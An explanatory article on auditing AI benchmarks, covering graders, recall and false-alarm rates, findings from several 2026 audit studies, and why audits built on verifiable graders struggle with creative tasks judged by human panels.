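# Auditing AI benchmarks whose ground truth is a human panel's approval

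## Benchmarks, graders and audits: the background

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a procedure for scoring a model's output. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers use the scores to compare models and track progress from year to year. Many benchmarks use tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with test suites. Others use tasks that have no correct answer, such as writing a story, which counts as good if its readers liked it or preferred it to another story.

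Either kind can contain faulty tasks, which make the results misleading for every model tested on them. Researchers have therefore built automated audits, in which a language model reads a benchmark's materials and reports faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ran such an audit on 168 benchmarks. They excluded creative generation because they judged that it offered nothing their method could check. Understanding that exclusion, and whether it is necessary, requires a few terms from software engineering and statistics.

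### What a task consists of

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. We can divide a task into three parts. The prompt contains the model's instructions. The environment is whatever the model works in, such as files, installed software or a simulated database, though some tasks have none. The grader scores the result.

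A verifiable grader uses a deterministic check, such as a test suite or a gold answer (the reference answer stored with the question), to decide whether an output passes, without relying on anyone's opinion. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has a grader of this kind. Each task gives the model a written report of a problem in a piece of open-source Python software, along with the software's code. The model changes the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. The solution passes only if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing that used to work has broken.

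Now suppose five readers grade stories written for the prompt "write a short story about a lighthouse keeper". Each reader marks a story out of ten, and the average is its score. One story gets 9, 8, 8, 3 and 2, and another gets five sixes. Both score 6, though three readers loved the first story and two disliked it, while all five were lukewarm about the second. Nobody can tell by rereading the stories which readers were right, and five other readers might have produced a different average. In a panel-judged benchmark like this one, the ground truth (the verdict treated as correct) is the ratings or preferences of a group of people.

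Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) built *LitBench*, a benchmark with a test set of 2,480 pairs of stories from the discussion site Reddit. They write that open-ended narratives "lack ground truths", so they use human preferences between the stories in each pair as the standard.

Many tasks have both verifiable and unverifiable parts. In one of Anthropic's examples, a customer-support agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. A database check can establish whether the refund went through, but whether the agent showed empathy is a matter of judgment. An auditor may therefore be able to check one part of a task with confidence and the other hardly at all.

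When no verifiable grader exists, there are alternatives to a mark out of ten. With pairwise preference, a judge says which of two outputs is better, without scoring either. With a grading rubric, the judge gives a verdict on each written criterion, often a plain yes or no. A model judge is a language model that does the judging in place of people, a practice often called LLM-as-a-judge, and it can use any of these formats. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes model judges as the dominant approach to automatic evaluation, with pairwise comparison and numerical scores the most studied formats and rubrics a more recent alternative.

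### What an audit looks for

A benchmark audit checks a benchmark's tasks and grading, not the models it tests. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, is for failures to reflect genuine limitations of the model and successes to reflect complete and valid solutions. A flawed task can cause good work to fail or bad work to pass.

The fault may be in any part of the task. Anthropic gives an example of a faulty prompt from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work at the command line. If the prompt requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a model can fail even if its script is correct.

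A benchmark's environment can also be faulty. MedAgentBench tests agents on a simulated electronic health record. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that when an agent tries to change a record there, it receives a message that its request "executed successfully", although no code performs the change. The grader scores the agent's request instead of the state of the record. The maintainers had documented the missing write as a deliberate simplification, so the defect is the false confirmation the agent receives.

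A grader can score answers incorrectly even when the prompt is clear. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a correct answer of "4.00" that loses the point because the grader accepts only "4". It also looks for wrong answer keys, and for questions with several valid readings where the key accepts only one.

Benchmark errors are not rare. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric language model, cites two well-known estimates. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten standard test sets, and Gema and colleagues found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. Newer and more elaborate benchmarks can have much higher error rates. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, after leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench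 Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, investigator agents that could run the code examined the tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. For example, some tests required details that the prompt never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

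That audit involved a lot of opinion. A test suite determines whether code passes, but not whether the tests are fair, and the engineers judged the tests more harshly than the agents did. Where the agent review had assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it in only 74% of cases. Auditing a verifiable grader still takes judgment, though the auditors can run the code and use the results as evidence.

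An auditor also has to tell a faulty task from a hard one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that in a good task, two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes. A very difficult programming problem can meet that standard, but the lighthouse story may well not, even with a carefully written prompt.

Each fault an audit reports is a finding, and each finding has a severity. Wang and colleagues call a finding minor if it is a gap that someone with enough expertise in the field could bridge, and major if it makes the task unsolvable.

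### The audit rubric and the grading rubric

The word "rubric" is confusing here because it has two meanings. A grading rubric is the set of written criteria a grader uses to score a model's output. An audit rubric is the set of written rules an auditor uses to decide whether a benchmark task is faulty.

For the lighthouse task, a grading rubric might cover whether the keeper is the central character and whether the ending follows from what came before. An audit rubric would cover the task rather than the story. It might include whether the prompt mentions the length limit that the readers enforced, or whether all five readers worked from the same instructions. The task can be sound even if a story scores zero on the grading rubric, and broken even if the stories are good.

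Wang and colleagues use "rubric" for both audit rubrics and grading rubrics. Their auditor follows "a standardized rubric", which is an audit rubric. They also list rubrics among the complicated grading mechanisms that make safety benchmarks prone to faults, and those are grading rubrics. A single finding can involve both. For example, one type of fault in their paper is a prompt that does not contain enough information to determine the answer "the rubric demands". An auditor who finds this fault has used an audit rubric to identify a mismatch between the prompt and a grading rubric.

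### How to tell whether an audit works

An audit sorts tasks into those it flags and those it passes over, and it can err both ways. Three proportions describe how well it does:

- Recall is the share of the faulty tasks that the audit flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of the sound tasks that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that land on faulty tasks.

*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compares two versions of an audit on 373 MMLU questions that experts had already reviewed, 9 of which they had marked as flawed. One version uses noise injection, which adds irrelevant material to the questions. The looser version also flags any question that a language-model classifier flags. The counts below follow from the published recall and precision, and the last row gives the average result of flagging each question by coin toss.

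| Audit | Questions flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | 2 | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0 of 364 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Noise injection or classifier | 11 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 7 of 364 (2%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Coin toss | about 187 | 4.5 of 9 (50%) | 182 of 364 (50%) | 2% |

The coin flags sound questions at the same rate as flawed ones, so it is useless even though it has the best recall of the three.

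Each row is an operating point, meaning a setting of the audit's strictness together with its recall and false-alarm rate. Adding the classifier moved the audit from one operating point to another, and acting only on major findings would do the same. The best point depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Someone who plans to delete every flagged question without looking will want few false alarms, whereas someone with experts on hand to review the flags can use a looser setting. But an operating point is useful only if recall is clearly higher than the false-alarm rate. If the two are about equal at every setting, adjusting the audit will not help, and its flags do not indicate which tasks are faulty.

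Precision needs more care than the other two, since it also depends on how common faults are. Only 2.4% of these 373 questions were flawed, so a false-alarm rate of 2% was enough to make most of the looser audit's flags wrong. On a benchmark where 30% of the tasks were broken, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 91%. (With only nine flawed questions to find, one more or one fewer moves recall by 11 points, so the percentages in the table are rough.)

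Calculating recall requires a full list of the faulty tasks, which seldom exists, whereas calculating precision only requires someone to check the flagged tasks. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* therefore reports how many of the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark are invalid, with two licensed medical professionals reviewing the medical ones. Both measures assume that a reviewer can tell whether a task is faulty by looking at it.

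### The benchmarks left out

Wang and colleagues took part of their sample from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sorted the benchmarks in those papers into sixteen domains and dropped seven, including creative generation. Their audit rubric compares an instruction with a verifiable grader, and they see "no meaningful operating point" for the rubric when the only standard of success is that "a panel of humans liked this output". In other words, they expect no setting at which the audit would flag faulty creative tasks at a clearly higher rate than sound ones. They mention this in an appendix as a reason for their choice of benchmarks and do not develop it further.

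The gap matters because people already disagree about how good AI is at open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They add that most evaluations of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it, and finds rapid progress nearly everywhere. Todd allows that creative writing may be one of a few exceptions, with progress slower than average but probably still fast.

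Both sides rely on panels of some kind. Kapoor and colleagues cite expert reviewers who rejected research papers written by AI agents. Todd's evidence on creative writing includes Text Arena, where people rate the work of different models side by side, and a newspaper quiz in which readers preferred AI-generated text to that of famous authors more than half the time. To decide which side is right, a reader has to know how far to trust these verdicts, and an audit that needs a verifiable grader cannot help with that.

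Faults in a panel-judged benchmark are also harder to notice. A broken coding task tends to show up in the results. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than the model incapable, and an engineer can confirm this by showing that a correct solution also fails. A panel of five readers, however, will return five marks for any story, and the marks look much the same whether or not the prompt was clear, and whether or not the readers understood what they were supposed to judge.

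*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), an audit that uses a statistical method from educational testing, reports pairs of outputs so close in quality that neither is consistently better, although the benchmark records a winner. Such pairs may do no harm in training data, where the noise averages out over many examples. But a benchmark treats each recorded winner as correct, so a model that prefers the other output loses the point.

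## How an automated audit checks a benchmark that has a verifiable grader

Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool by Wang and colleagues, uses two language-model agents. An evidence collector gathers the benchmark's materials, and an auditor inspects the tasks one at a time.

### From a benchmark to a list of findings

Benchmarks store their tasks in different ways. A Terminal-Bench 2 task is a folder of files, a SWE-bench task is an entry in a data file, and a quiz task may be just a question and its answer. The evidence collector downloads the code and data, works out what counts as one task, and writes a script that turns every task into the same kind of record. Each record contains the prompt and reference answer, along with the locations of the reference solution and tests. The collector also notes where to find the grading code. As a result, the auditor can use one rubric for all 168 benchmarks.

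The auditor, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, starts a fresh session for every task so that one audit cannot influence the next. Its instructions require it to open every file in the record instead of guessing from file names, to cite a file for each claim, and to report a fault only if the evidence supports it. An audit costs about $0.60 per task on average, or about $300 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

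The tool has two modes. In static mode, the auditor sees only the task's definition, including the prompt, the reference answer and the tests. In trajectory mode, it also sees recordings of AI agents attempting the task, along with the test results for their work. A recording can expose faults that nobody would notice from the definition alone, such as software that has changed since the benchmark came out. On eight benchmarks audited in both modes, trajectory mode raised the share of tasks with a major finding by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Static mode found only about half of the major problems that trajectory mode identified.

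An auditor that sees an agent fail might wrongly blame the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that, on most of the benchmarks, trajectory mode also flagged a fair number of tasks that the agent had passed.

Every finding belongs to one of three categories, which match the three parts of a task. Wang and colleagues give an example of each:

- **Instruction:** the prompt asks for sorted records, but the test accepts only descending order by a field that the prompt never mentions.
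- **Environment:** the prompt tells the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, which nobody installed.
- **Evaluation:** the grader fails a correct program because the output lacks a line break at the end.

To decide how severe a problem is, the auditor imagines giving only the prompt to five competent developers in the relevant field. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task has a finding. The problem is minor (severity 1) if expertise is enough to infer what the prompt omits, even if this takes deliberate effort, such as consulting documentation, and some developers would choose another reasonable approach and fail. It is major (severity 2) if expertise is not enough, or if a test checks something other than what the prompt asks for.

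The audit rubric is meant to catch failures of interpretation rather than skill. It therefore assigns a severity of 0 to tasks that are clear but very hard, and to tasks with vague prompts where anyone in the field would know the standard approach, even though many models might fail both kinds.

The five developers are imaginary, so the severity is one model's prediction of what they would do. But anyone who doubts the prediction can check it by hiring real developers and running the existing tests on their solutions.

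### One finding, from prompt to verdict

The Terminal-Bench 2 task install-windows-3.11 involves running an old version of Windows inside QEMU, a program that imitates a computer. As part of the task, the agent must set up QEMU so that other programs can send it keystrokes. They can reach QEMU's control channel over a network connection or through a special file called a socket, which can be anywhere on the disk, and the channel can use either of two command languages. The prompt doesn't specify the type of connection, the socket's location, or the command language.

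The auditor then reads the test, which connects to a socket at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock and sends commands such as "sendkey f1" in one of the two languages. An agent that puts its socket anywhere else fails, even if its keyboard control works. Running the reference solution would not have revealed this problem, because it happens to use the same location as the test and so passes.

Five experienced system administrators would have no reason to choose that file name, and no manual or convention would point them to it. The auditor therefore recorded a major instruction finding and suggested either stating the location in the prompt or letting the test accept any working control channel. A human reviewer agreed with the finding.

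The benchmark's maintainers fixed the same fault. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the repaired benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, in *Benchmarks as Software*. Both the prompt and the test for this task changed, and the pass rate across the agents they ran rose from 0% to 23.3%. So the task had been broken, but it was also hard, since most attempts still fail.

Readers can check this example without trusting the auditor's taste. The test file gives the socket's location but the prompt doesn't, and a sceptic can confirm that the test fails when the socket is moved.

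Some findings depend on facts from outside the benchmark. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, shows a painting and asks what kind of place it was made for. The answer in the key is "royal palace", but the auditor identified the painting as Fra Angelico's *Annunciation* from the convent of San Marco in Florence, so the correct option is "religious institution". A reviewer can confirm the painting's origin in an art history book.

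### What the audit found

Wang and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks. It reported at least one major finding in 25.7% of them and only minor findings in another 15.1%, with large differences between fields.

| Field | Tasks | At least one major finding | Only minor findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medical | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
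| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Multimodal | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| All fields | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Major findings are rarest in mathematics and coding, where grading relies mostly on numerical answers and test suites. In mathematics, 65% of the major findings are faults in how the question is worded.

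Most findings in safety (51%) and retrieval (57%) concern the grading itself. Wang and colleagues attribute this to answers with many parts, which often need a model judge or a rubric. They mention faults such as unreliable model judges and tests that cover too little.

These percentages measure flags, not confirmed faults. A field's rate could be high because its benchmarks are worse, because the auditor raises more false alarms there, or both. Someone would have to check the flags to find out.

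### How far the audit is right

Wang and colleagues first compared their audit with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed for 22 tasks. They set aside four tasks where the changes were routine maintenance and identified 21 separate faults in the other 18. In trajectory mode, the audit found the same root cause for 14 of these faults, a strict recall of 66.7%. It flagged something close to the fault in three more, so recall is 81.0% if partial matches count. One fault it missed was in a task where leftover files allowed agents to cheat.

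The researchers then checked a sample of the audit's findings by hand. Of 56 major findings from static mode, about 41 (73%) were fully correct and another 10 were partly correct, which together make 91%. Minor findings were somewhat less accurate, with 63% fully correct and 83% at least partly correct. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor used trajectory mode, 23 of 25 major findings were fully correct.

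One rejected finding came from a task in which an agent fills in a table of AI models with links to official sources. For one model, the grader accepts only a link to a private individual's copy of the code. The auditor called this a major fault because an agent that follows the instructions would give a different link. The reviewer disagreed, which shows that people and auditors can differ about whether a task is fair even when the list of accepted answers is fixed.

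There are three reasons to be careful with these figures.

First, the list of repairs was not entirely independent of AI auditing. The maintainers worked without seeing Wang and colleagues' findings, but Buchanan and colleagues report that the maintainers found some of the faults with their own language-model auditor. If similar models overlook similar faults, those faults are missing from both lists, and the measured recall is too high.

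Second, the recall figure comes from trajectory mode, while the 25.7% comes from static mode, which is weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, static mode reported major findings in 85 of the 731 tasks, while OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 of them broken. Someone who acted only on the major findings would have caught at most 85 of those 200. Finding no major problems in static mode is therefore weak evidence that a task is sound.

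Third, the hand-reviewed sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. None was a safety or medical benchmark, and nobody has measured the audit's precision in those two fields, where it raised the most flags.

Wang and colleagues also show that removing flagged tasks raises models' average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The increase does not show that the flags are correct, because removing hard tasks would also raise scores.

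Despite these problems, the recall and precision figures are meaningful because people could check whether each finding was correct. Maintainers could compare a test with the prompt and change one of them, and a reviewer could make the same comparison for each of the 56 findings. Without such a check, nobody could count the numerator of either figure.

### Other audits and what they compare

Four other audits use different methods, but each relies on something that fixes the right answer.

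*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that came out a month before Auto Benchmark Audit. It gives a language model the instructions, the reference program, the grading script and a description of the environment together. The model checks each against the others and merges findings that a single repair would resolve. In one task from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the instructions required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that spells out a molecule's structure. The grading script searched the list for the drug's ordinary name, so an answer in the requested format would fail.

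Buchanan and colleagues added a step in which an agent runs the task's reference solution. This helps detect what they call task drift, where a task breaks after release because a website or software package has changed. Their cheaper auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted, but a known correct solution that no longer passes shows that something has gone wrong, whatever the auditors conclude. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Sixteen of these (57%) had a mismatch between the instructions and the test, as in the QEMU example.

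For benchmarks about applying written rules, the rules themselves can serve as the standard. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine such benchmarks. In one tax case, the form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the reference answers left out the zero rule and carried −$1,090 forward. It calculated a refund of $387, when under the form's instructions the taxpayer owed $703. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the benchmark's 300 reference answers.

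Xiao and Cai also found a grader that deleted decimal points before reading an answer, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. After they fixed both faults and rescored the answers three models had already given, the number accepted rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* takes a statistical approach that does not involve reading the questions at all. It starts from the results of 40 to 91 models on each benchmark and assumes that the benchmark measures a single ability. The probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is then

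P(correct) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, zⱼ is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A more able model has a better chance on every question, so the results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong models tend to get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong. The method ranks questions by their average correlation with the others, and experts review the 50 most suspicious. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid.

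The method assumes that a benchmark tests a single ability, so good questions may look suspicious if the benchmark tests two unrelated skills. The method also requires an answer key, even though it doesn't use the key directly, because someone has to mark each model's answers right or wrong before the results can be correlated.

| Audit | What fixes the right answer | How people or programs check a finding |
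|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Tests or a gold answer | Comparison with maintainers' repairs, and review by hand |
| Tu and colleagues | Reference program and grading script | Confirmation by the benchmark's authors, and comparison with experts' revisions |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Reference solution and tests | Running the reference solution, and review by maintainers |
| Xiao and Cai | Written policy and the facts of the case | Recalculating the answer and rescoring old responses |
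| *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* | Answer key | Review by people who know the subject |

The limits these researchers set on their work follow from the middle column. Wang and colleagues exclude creative generation, Tu and colleagues open-ended conversation, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* leaves free-response questions to future work.

### How well the other audits work

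The figures for these audits are not directly comparable because each team checked its results against a different list of faults. Tu and colleagues reported 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that the faults are real, but it doesn't independently measure recall, since the list came from the audit itself.

A better test of BenchGuard used 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark in which experts had separately corrected 24 faults. The best single model found the exact cause of 13, and five models together found 20. But the five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, so reviewing them all would have taken much more reading. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 using the same model as the best single BenchGuard run.

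The experts' list was also incomplete. In one BIXBench task, the reference program silently dropped two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not listed it, so the comparison counted those findings as unmatched. Tu and colleagues therefore avoid calling their match rate precision.

We can calculate both recall and the false-alarm rate only for the Terminal-Bench audit. Buchanan and colleagues report 71.4% recall and 57.1% precision against the final set of repairs, which corresponds to flagging 20 of the 28 repaired tasks and 15 of the other 61. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 25%, well below the recall, so the flags help to separate faulty tasks from sound ones. But the audit had influenced the choice of repairs, and Buchanan and colleagues say that the figures measure agreement with the release rather than independent discovery.

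They also tried their method on 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index. People reviewed all 34, including those the audit had not flagged, which few other studies have done. The audit flagged 14 tasks, and 12 of them were faulty. The reviewers also found faults that the audit had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers.

Xiao and Cai give no comparable rates. They chose which cases to examine closely, and their review used language models and no experts in tax or law. Anyone can confirm their strongest findings with arithmetic.

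### Where a fixed answer is not enough

An audit that looks for contradictions can miss an error that all of a benchmark's materials share. Xiao and Cai describe a reference program for a tax case that counted one dependent twice and forgot the taxpayer. The two mistakes cancelled out, giving the correct exemption of $4,000, and the program passed its check. In another benchmark, the code that generated some of the reference answers was wrong, and rerunning it reproduced the wrong answers. An auditor has to consult the written rules to catch errors like these.

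BIXBench uses model judges to grade some of its tasks. One of the five models in the BenchGuard study flagged seven cases in which the judge was too closely tied to one way of solving the problem, and the other four flagged none. The experts' corrections can't be used to check which models were right, because all 24 concerned the questions or the reference answers.

An audit can sometimes reveal an error without establishing the right answer. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a recorded series of actions breaks a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records in which the policy and the actions were identical but the labels differed. If the model is given only the policy and the actions, the labels in a group cannot all be right. But the inconsistency does not show which label to keep, so they left these cases unresolved.

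In one question from ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, a doctor is rushing to treat a badly injured patient when the national anthem begins to play and everyone is expected to stand still. According to the answer key, the doctor should run back by a route where nobody will see. The review in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* favours running straight back and classes the question as ambiguous. The key reflects what the exam writers approve of, and no test or calculation can show that they are wrong.

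## Why the same audit cannot separate good tasks from bad when a panel decides

The ThaiExam answer key may record only what the exam writers approved of, but they fixed it before anyone sat the exam. When a panel judges stories, no key exists until the panel has read them. Wang and colleagues left benchmarks of this kind out of their audit.

### The exclusion

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues give a reason for dropping each of the seven fields. They dropped speech, video and satellite-image benchmarks, for example, because these mostly test specialised models and the study was about general-purpose ones. They dropped creative generation because it doesn't suit the audit. The rubric needs a verifiable grader, but they call the grading of creative work inherently subjective, and so see "no meaningful operating point" for the rubric.

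Wang and colleagues assert this but report no test of it, so the claim depends on the reasoning behind it, which they leave the reader to work out. A test would not be hard to design, because the claim is about two measurable rates, recall and false alarms. Someone could plant known faults in some creative tasks, run the audit at several levels of strictness, and see whether it flags the damaged tasks more often than the rest.

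### What the audit takes for granted

The audit rubric defines a finding as a gap between what the prompt tells the agent and what the tests require. An auditor can find such a gap only if the pass condition is set before the agent produces its output, the benchmark stores that condition where the auditor can read it, and the auditor can tell a grader's mistake from a difference of opinion.

In the QEMU task, the test required a socket at a particular location before any agent had started work, so an auditor could tell in advance which solutions would fail. Nobody can do that for the lighthouse story, because the readers form their verdict as they read. In their own audit, Buchanan and colleagues set a "feasibility floor", which requires that a known correct solution and the verifier both run reliably within the benchmark's budget. The lighthouse task has no known correct solution, because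 even a story that one panel loved might get a poor average from another.

The auditor works from files, so it matters what is stored in them. Wang and colleagues call it critical that the evidence collector locate the grading logic, because the auditor must know both the answer and how the benchmark determines correctness. With a panel, the files contain at most the readers' instructions and marks, not what led the readers to give those marks. Other audits also depend on what the auditor can read. *AgentSuite* presents an auditing pipeline that looks for mismatches between connected parts of a task, such as the user's request, the tools and the expected answer. The auditor needs access to both parts to find a mismatch between them.

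An auditor can easily tell a mistake from an opinion when a grader deletes an answer's decimal point. But a reader who gives 2 out of 10 to a story that three others loved may have misread the instructions, skimmed the story, or simply disliked it, and the auditor can't tell which from the mark alone.

This last problem can also affect a benchmark that stores its answers in advance. For *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected people's preferences between replies in long conversations that mix text and images, and built a test of how well models judge such conversations. The human labels existed before any model took the test, but if an auditor prefers the reply that the people rejected, the files do not show whether the label is a mistake or a considered preference.

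*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on how often a suspicious preference is really a mistake. It compares methods for cleaning the preference data that developers use to train models. Most of the methods treat a label as wrong when other models disagree with it. Five of the methods were tested in two versions, one that deletes the suspect labels and one that reverses them. Yeh and Li trained a model on each cleaned dataset and had GPT-4o compare its responses with those of a model trained on the original data.

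Deleting the suspect labels did better than reversing them in 14 of the 20 comparisons and worse in 5, with one tie. If the labels were plain mistakes, reversing them should have worked at least as well, because it turns each error into a correct example. Many of them were probably close calls, or preferences that the other models did not share. This result is only suggestive, since a model judge decided these comparisons too.

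### The audit rubric applied to a lighthouse story

Suppose a benchmark contains the prompt "write a short story about a lighthouse keeper" and counts a story as passing if five readers give it an average score of at least 7 out of 10. The audit rubric refers to developers and tests, so we have to substitute writers for developers and readers' scores for tests. Each clause can then be interpreted literally or leniently.

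| Clause of the audit rubric, in short | Literal reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, the files or standard knowledge must supply everything needed to pass | The prompt never says what these readers enjoy, and no expertise reveals it, so this is a major finding | Every writer knows that readers want a good story, so there is no finding |
| It is a fault if competent people could disagree about what the prompt asks and the tests accept only one interpretation | One writer produces a ghost story and another a quiet portrait, and the panel passes only the portrait | Both interpretations were acceptable, and the panel would have passed a better ghost story |
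| It is a fault if the tests enforce details that the prompt never specifies | A reader took off three points for a sad ending | The reader expressed a taste and enforced nothing |
| It is a fault if the tests reject a solution that does what the prompt describes | Any story about a lighthouse keeper does so, which makes every failing story evidence of a fault | The prompt obviously meant a good story, and a dull one does not do what it describes |
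| A vague prompt is acceptable if the expected approach is standard in the field | Fiction has no standard approach, so the exemption does not apply | Writing something people enjoy is the standard approach |

The table's entries would be much the same if the prompt were about a wedding or a lost dog instead of lighthouses. An auditor who reads the rubric literally will therefore flag nearly every task in the benchmark, while one who reads it leniently will flag almost none, and neither will learn much about any particular task.

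The thought experiment with five competent developers does not help either. If we substitute five competent writers, the rubric gives a finding to any prompt where most of their work would fail, and that depends on the pass mark. If competent writers usually score about 6, a pass mark of 7 produces a finding on every prompt in the benchmark, and a pass mark of 5 produces none. Pairwise preference has a similar problem. One story in each pair has to lose, so equally good writers will lose half the time however good the prompt is.

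The rubric also exempts tasks that are clear but hard, where people fail for lack of skill. A story with an average score of 4 may come from a poor writer, or from a good one whose style did not suit these five people. An auditor can't apply the exemption without knowing which is the case.

It might seem that a sensible auditor could find a middle way and flag only the unusually vague prompts. It would flag "write a story" but not "write 500 words in the second person about a lighthouse keeper's last night at work". The flags would then differ from task to task, but they would track how much the prompt specifies, and in creative work that is often a deliberate choice. An open prompt may be a good test of invention. If vague prompts are no more likely than detailed ones to be faulty, flagging them tells us nothing about faults. (They might be more likely to be faulty, for instance because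 readers who lack guidance each judge something different. The experiment with planted faults would not settle that, but a comparison of panel votes on vague and detailed prompts could.)

### Why changing the strictness does not help

Suppose a benchmark has 100 creative tasks, 10 of them faulty, and the audit's flags are unrelated to the faults. The last row of the table shows the results for the same benchmark if the audit instead had the recall and false-alarm rate of the Terminal-Bench audit by Buchanan and colleagues.

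| Audit | Faulty tasks flagged, of 10 | Sound tasks flagged, of 90 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, flags 90% of tasks | 9 | 81 | 10% |
| Lenient, flags 5% of tasks | 0.5 on average | 4.5 on average | 10% |
| With the Terminal-Bench rates | 7.1 on average | 22.1 on average | 24% |

In the first two rows, precision equals the base rate, which is the share of all tasks that are faulty. This holds at any strictness. If π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

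precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

When flags are unrelated to faults, r equals f, so the two cancel and leave π. A reviewer who checks the flagged tasks will then find faults no faster than by picking tasks at random. At the Terminal-Bench rates, the reviewer would find more than twice as many faults in the same number of tasks.

Some common ways of reporting an audit, such as giving only its recall, would hide the problem. The strict audit has a recall of 90%, but it also raises 81 false alarms. One safeguard is to count a fault as found only if the audit also names the right cause. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* applied this rule to coding benchmarks whose developers had acknowledged the faults, and found that counting flags alone had overstated true detection by up to 54 percentage points. An audit that objects to every story prompt because the prompt doesn't reveal the readers'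 tastes would almost never name the right cause.

Small samples can also mislead. If the lenient audit flags five tasks at random, there is a 42% chance that at least one is faulty. A reviewer who checks all five will then measure a precision of at least 20%, which is at least twice the base rate, even though the flags contain no information about which tasks are faulty.

One way to make an audit stricter is to act only on major findings, but this works only if the severity labels reflect how serious the problems are. Tu and colleagues warn that the severity and confidence labels in their own audit are not calibrated, even though that audit has reference programs to work from.

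All of this assumes that the flags are unrelated to the faults. The two readings of the rubric make that plausible for objections about the panel's taste, but do not show that it holds for every fault a creative task can have.

### Preference-based benchmarks that went through the audit anyway

Wang and colleagues excluded benchmarks by field. They used a language model to help sort the NeurIPS papers into fields, and took the rest of their sample from benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases. As a result, several benchmarks that draw on people's preferences entered the sample under other fields.

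| Benchmark | Field in the sample | Tasks audited | Tasks with major findings | Tasks with minor findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrefCleanBench | Safety and alignment | 116 | 115 (99%) | 0 |
| InterMT | Safety and alignment | 200 | 139 (70%) | 47 (24%) |
| Artificial Hivemind | Safety and alignment | 500 | 255 (51%) | 28 (6%) |
| GDPval | Professional work | 220 | 80 (36%) | 95 (43%) |
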